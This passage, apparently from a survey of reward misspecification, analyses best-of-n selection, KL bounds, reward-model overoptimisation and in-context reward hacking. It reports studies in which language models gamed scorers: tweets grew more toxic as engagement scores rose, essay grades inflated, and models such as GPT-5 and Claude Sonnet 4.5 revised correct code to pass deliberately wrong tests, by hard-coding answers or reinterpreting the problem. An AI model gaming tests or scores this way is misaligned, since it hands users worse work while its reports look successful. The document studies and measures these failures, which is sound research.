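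Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot safe. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 2 steps and crosses lava, while the detour takes 5 steps. Crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points.

| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −2 | 8 | 18 | 8 | −2 |
| Detour | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

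Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with risk-averse planning because a robot that maximises the average reward drives into the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, lists several versions of this planning, such as maximising the worst-case reward for each state or for the whole route.

In their grid-world tests, a robot that took the reward literally crossed the lava, while the researchers' cautious robot went around it. In another test, two sensors whose readings had always matched during design gave different readings, and on some squares only one of them detected the target. The literal robot went to those squares, while the cautious one chose a target that both sensors detected. The drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid a new surface that was safe. The exact calculation is also impractical, since it requires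 working out the best behaviour for every reward the designer might have written, so the researchers approximate it.

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, because many participants wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others. But 17 per cent of the rewards failed even in the easier layouts, which violates the method's main assumption that a reward works in the setting it was designed for. CoastRunners violates it too, because the score failed in the game OpenAI had chosen it for. An agent using inverse reward design there would treat circling in the lagoon as evidence of what its designers wanted.

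## Optimising a flawed score without changing the weights

A flawed score can do harm even if nobody trains a policy on it. A program can collect several answers from a fixed language model and return the one with the highest score, or show the model its answer's score and ask it to try again. Either way, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

### Choosing the best of n answers

In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes n answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that 60 per cent of a model's answers are obviously wrong, 39 per cent are right, and 1 per cent contain a hidden mistake but look even better to the scorer than the right ones. The scorer gives them 1, 2 and 3 points respectively. The program returns a right answer if the n answers include at least one right one and none with a hidden mistake:

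P(right) = 0.99^n − 0.60^n

| n | Average score | Right answers | Limit on the shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 39% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.91 | 83% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 2.06 | 91% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 2.15 | 85% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.47 | 53% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 2.92 | 8% | 4.55 |

The first few extra answers help because they make it more likely that at least one is right. By the eighth, at least one is almost certainly right, and each further answer mainly adds another chance of a hidden mistake.

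The same calculation applies to the exploits recorded in the previous section. If a policy exploits a scoring fault in 1 per cent of its episodes, and no honest episode scores as high, a user who runs it 100 times and keeps the best episode will end up with an exploit 63 per cent of the time.

### How far selection moves the output

The last column of the table uses a standard bound, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024):

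KL(best-of-n, original model) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and preference training uses it as a penalty. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms. For n = 16, the limit is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats.

The formula follows from ranking all possible answers by score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. Selecting the best of n answers multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n · u^(n−1). KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. The average of log u over those answers is −1/n, which gives log n − (n − 1)/n. When answers repeat or tie, selection changes the distribution less, so the formula is an upper limit.

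Since n · u^(n−1) is never more than n, no answer becomes more than n times as likely as before. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same ceiling. If one answer in 1,000 gets a wrongly high score, best-of-16 will return such an answer at most 1.6 per cent of the time. If the model makes a particular mistake in 10 per cent of its answers, the ceiling gives no protection once n reaches 10.

### Which scorers make things worse

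Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average quality of the selected answers as

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

where Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at rank u. With n = 64, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1 per cent of scores. A scorer can therefore do well on a test that averages over all answers and still be unreliable on the ones that selection returns.

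More samples can lower quality only if Q(u) falls somewhere, and when n is large only the top ranks matter. Suppose the score is the true quality plus a random error that doesn't depend on the quality. An extremely high score then means a very good answer, a very large error, or both. If the errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that high scores remain good evidence of quality, and quality keeps rising with n. If very large errors are relatively common, the highest scores are almost no evidence of quality, and the selected answers are no better than average. They can be worse than average if the scorer's errors are largest on bad answers, even when the errors are normally distributed.

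Gui and colleagues also checked 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than the average answer. One reward model did best with n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others reduced accuracy from n = 2 onwards, the worst of them by 17 points. A decline is therefore far from universal, but where it happens, selecting among any number of answers may not help. The other combinations could still decline beyond 32 answers, which this check didn't cover.

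These checks require knowing which answers are right. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) proposes a warning sign computed from the scores alone, for scorers that separate right and wrong answers reasonably well. Gui and colleagues tried the spread of the scores instead, and it predicted trouble no better than chance.

### Stopping at the right n

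Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as selection gets stronger, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once. They call this theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although it allows for quality that never falls.

The theorem is also too broad, because it is stated for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose the answers a scorer ranks in the bottom half are wrong, those from the 50th to the 90th percentile are right, those from the 90th to the 99.9th are wrong, and those above that are right. Best-of-n then returns a right answer 40 per cent of the time with n = 1, 61 per cent with n = 3, 7 per cent with n = 30 and 95 per cent with n = 3,000, so the curve turns twice. The version that Gui and colleagues prove allows for this, because it says only that the curve can't have more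 turns than Q(u) does. Under both versions, a scorer that goes wrong only near the top gives a single peak.

HedgeTune, the remedy that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for that peak. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, replaces the proxy scores with ranks, and finds the n for which

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The bracket is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative for ranks below it. At n = 16 this threshold is 0.94, so drawing another sample shifts probability towards the top-ranked 6 per cent of answers. The equation holds when this shift no longer improves average quality.

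They also tune a softer rule that picks one of the n answers at random, weighting each by exp(λ · score), as described earlier. In one test, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the true scores for the top 5 per cent. From about n = 50, the tuned soft rule got about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n.

A more realistic test used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. A larger reward model provided the "true" scores. Where the true score under best-of-n declined, tuning found the peak. The best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the small reward model, when that model was misleading from the start. The method's main limitation is that it needs true scores, though only once. A team with an accurate judge that is too slow for everyday use could use it to calibrate a faster scorer.

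The amount of selection that a reward model can support also depends on how many comparisons it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL shift. Once K is well above log M, further optimisation has little left to gain and may do harm. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 25 per cent. The law fitted their experiments closely, though a large reward model supplied the preferences instead of people.

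### When the score goes into the prompt

In best-of-n, the scores never reach the model. ICRL prompting and similar methods put them in the prompt, so the model can exploit the scorer's mistakes in its next attempt. This is called *in-context reward hacking*. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets also became more toxic.

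There, toxicity was a side effect that the engagement score didn't measure. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) asked whether the score itself can drift from human judgment when the model and people grade by the same written criteria. They started with 23 college application essays. GPT-3.5 graded each essay from 1 to 10 and gave written feedback, a second copy of GPT-3.5 rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three people with a background in the humanities also graded each version.

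GPT-3.5's grades rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only area where both sets of grades improved steadily. When GPT-3.5 graded the same essays without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human scores, so poor judgment of essays alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap also shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the grader were given different numbers of earlier drafts. Jane Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misinterpret the criteria in the same way. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores for its essays were rising by the end.

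A user could therefore reduce the problem by having each draft graded in a fresh conversation. But both models are old, and the study doesn't show whether newer ones need this precaution.

### Revising correct code to pass wrong tests

A program can also get the wrong signal from an ordinary software test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, studied this alongside a new training method of that name, which teaches a language model to improve a program after reading earlier attempts and test results. (This group is unrelated to the Decision Transformer paper.)

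Each programming problem has four public tests, which provide feedback, and a larger set of hidden tests, which determine whether the program is correct. The researchers swapped the answers of two public tests that had different answers, so both became wrong. The model wrote a program, received one public test that the program failed, and revised the program, up to eight times. It couldn't change the tests. The experiment covered 184 problems with 16 runs each.

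One problem was to recognise prime numbers. After the swap, the tests required programs to classify 0 as prime and 2 as not prime. One program already treated 2 as not prime, with a comment citing the feedback. When the next test required 0 to be prime, the model added a special case for 0.

The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all the hidden tests. It also counts the revisions in which a model had just been given a wrong test and changed its program to pass that test, and the program still passed the correct public tests.

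| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight | Revisions fitted to a wrong test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 879 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 698 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 229 |
| Qwen3 8B, COBALT | 47.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 855 |
| Qwen3 8B, COBALT with wrong tests | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.5 | 85 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 25.0 | 61 |
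| R1-Distill 8B, COBALT | 40.3 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 196 |
| R1-Distill 8B, COBALT with wrong tests | 42.5 | 44.1 | 40.3 | 119 |

For all six models that had not trained on wrong tests, the first program was correct more often than any of its eight revisions. Revision helps when the feedback is correct. On the full set of 250 problems with unaltered tests, the COBALT version of Qwen3 improved from 46.6 to 56.9 per cent over eight revisions.

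Each model had about 23,500 opportunities to revise, from 184 problems with 16 runs per problem and eight revisions per run. GPT-5 fitted its code to a wrong test in nearly 4 per cent of revisions and Claude in 3 per cent. For both models, these revisions came from about 10 per cent of runs. GPT-5's were concentrated in 30 problems, where it tended to fit its code to the most recent test and then change back. Claude's were spread over 57 problems, and its errors accumulated. The true rates of harm are probably higher, because the count leaves out revisions that broke the program without passing the wrong test.

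Only some of these changes look like cheating. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 sort them into types, and it agreed with the researchers on 47 of 50 examples. Most models rarely hard-coded the wrong answer and more often reinterpreted the problem so that the wrong test made sense. A programmer who trusted the tests might do the same, so "reward hacking" is a loose term for it. Reinterpretation is also harder to spot than hard-coding, because the new program looks like a real attempt to solve a slightly different problem.

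COBALT training increased the number of fitted revisions from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill. Part of the increase may come from greater skill, because a revision counts only if the program also passes the correct public tests. But Qwen3 hard-coded in 435 cases, up from 73, which suggests that training also made the model rely too much on feedback.

To counter this, the researchers added wrong tests to the training data. They reran recorded programs against altered tests and replaced the old feedback with the misleading results, so the model didn't have to write new programs. This cut Qwen3's fitted revisions by 90 per cent, and its programs now improved over the eight revisions. R1-Distill benefited less and still finished slightly below its starting point. On a separate benchmark with correct feedback, the Qwen3 version trained with wrong tests included scored about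 half a point lower than the ordinary COBALT version. Training and testing used the same kind of error, swapped answers, so other kinds of wrong feedback might still mislead the models.

### Is it safer to leave the weights alone?

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways to optimise a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs (best-of-n) and revising a stored prompt. Wahi works through an example with five possible answers and reports no new experiments with language models. One flawed scorer overrates two rare, poor answers, and another overrates a worthless answer that the model already gives half the time. Wahi approximates training and prompting with simple formulas but calculates best-of-n exactly.

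| Method | True quality, rare answers overrated | True quality, common answer overrated |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Stand-in for training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best of 4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Stand-in for prompting | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Prompting looks safest with the first scorer because its formula can't concentrate entirely on the rare answers. It loses this advantage with the second scorer because the bad answer is already common. Best-of-n would look much better in the first column if it stopped at n = 8, where quality peaks at 0.68. These results don't support a general ranking of the methods because they depend on where the scorer's errors lie and how strongly each method optimises the score.

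The KL bound limits how far selection can move a model's output, but a small move towards a scorer's mistake can do more harm than a large move elsewhere. In a 2026 study by Liu, Mou and colleagues, which Wahi discusses, reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, was more effective at finding loopholes than methods that left them alone, with a 25-fold gap in an example about social-media engagement. Wahi warns against treating that number as a general measure of the extra risk from training.

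The clearest advantage of test-time steering is that it is easy to undo. If a scorer is faulty, an operator can replace it, or switch it off to return to the original model, and either change takes effect from the next answer. With best-of-n, reducing n may be enough to limit the problem. An operator can also go back to an earlier copy of a trained model, but using a corrected score then requires another training run.

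On the other hand, a developer can test a trained model before releasing it, although testing won't find every fault. Best-of-n optimises the score again on every new prompt, including prompts that nobody has tested. In the example at the start of this section, 1,000 requests with n = 16 would return about 150 answers with hidden mistakes, compared with about 10 without selection.

Stored prompts can carry a mistake into later uses. Wahi describes a production system that automatically revised its own instructions to satisfy a language-model judge. One revision added vocabulary that the judge favoured and raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. In another incident, corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules. People can inspect a stored prompt and restore an old version more easily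 than they can inspect and undo a fault in the weights, though reading an instruction doesn't reveal everything it will make the model do.

Systems that combine these methods are harder to repair. A bad instruction can make a mistake more common, and best-of-n can then select answers that contain it. If developers later train on those answers, the mistake enters the weights, and switching off the scorer no longer removes it.
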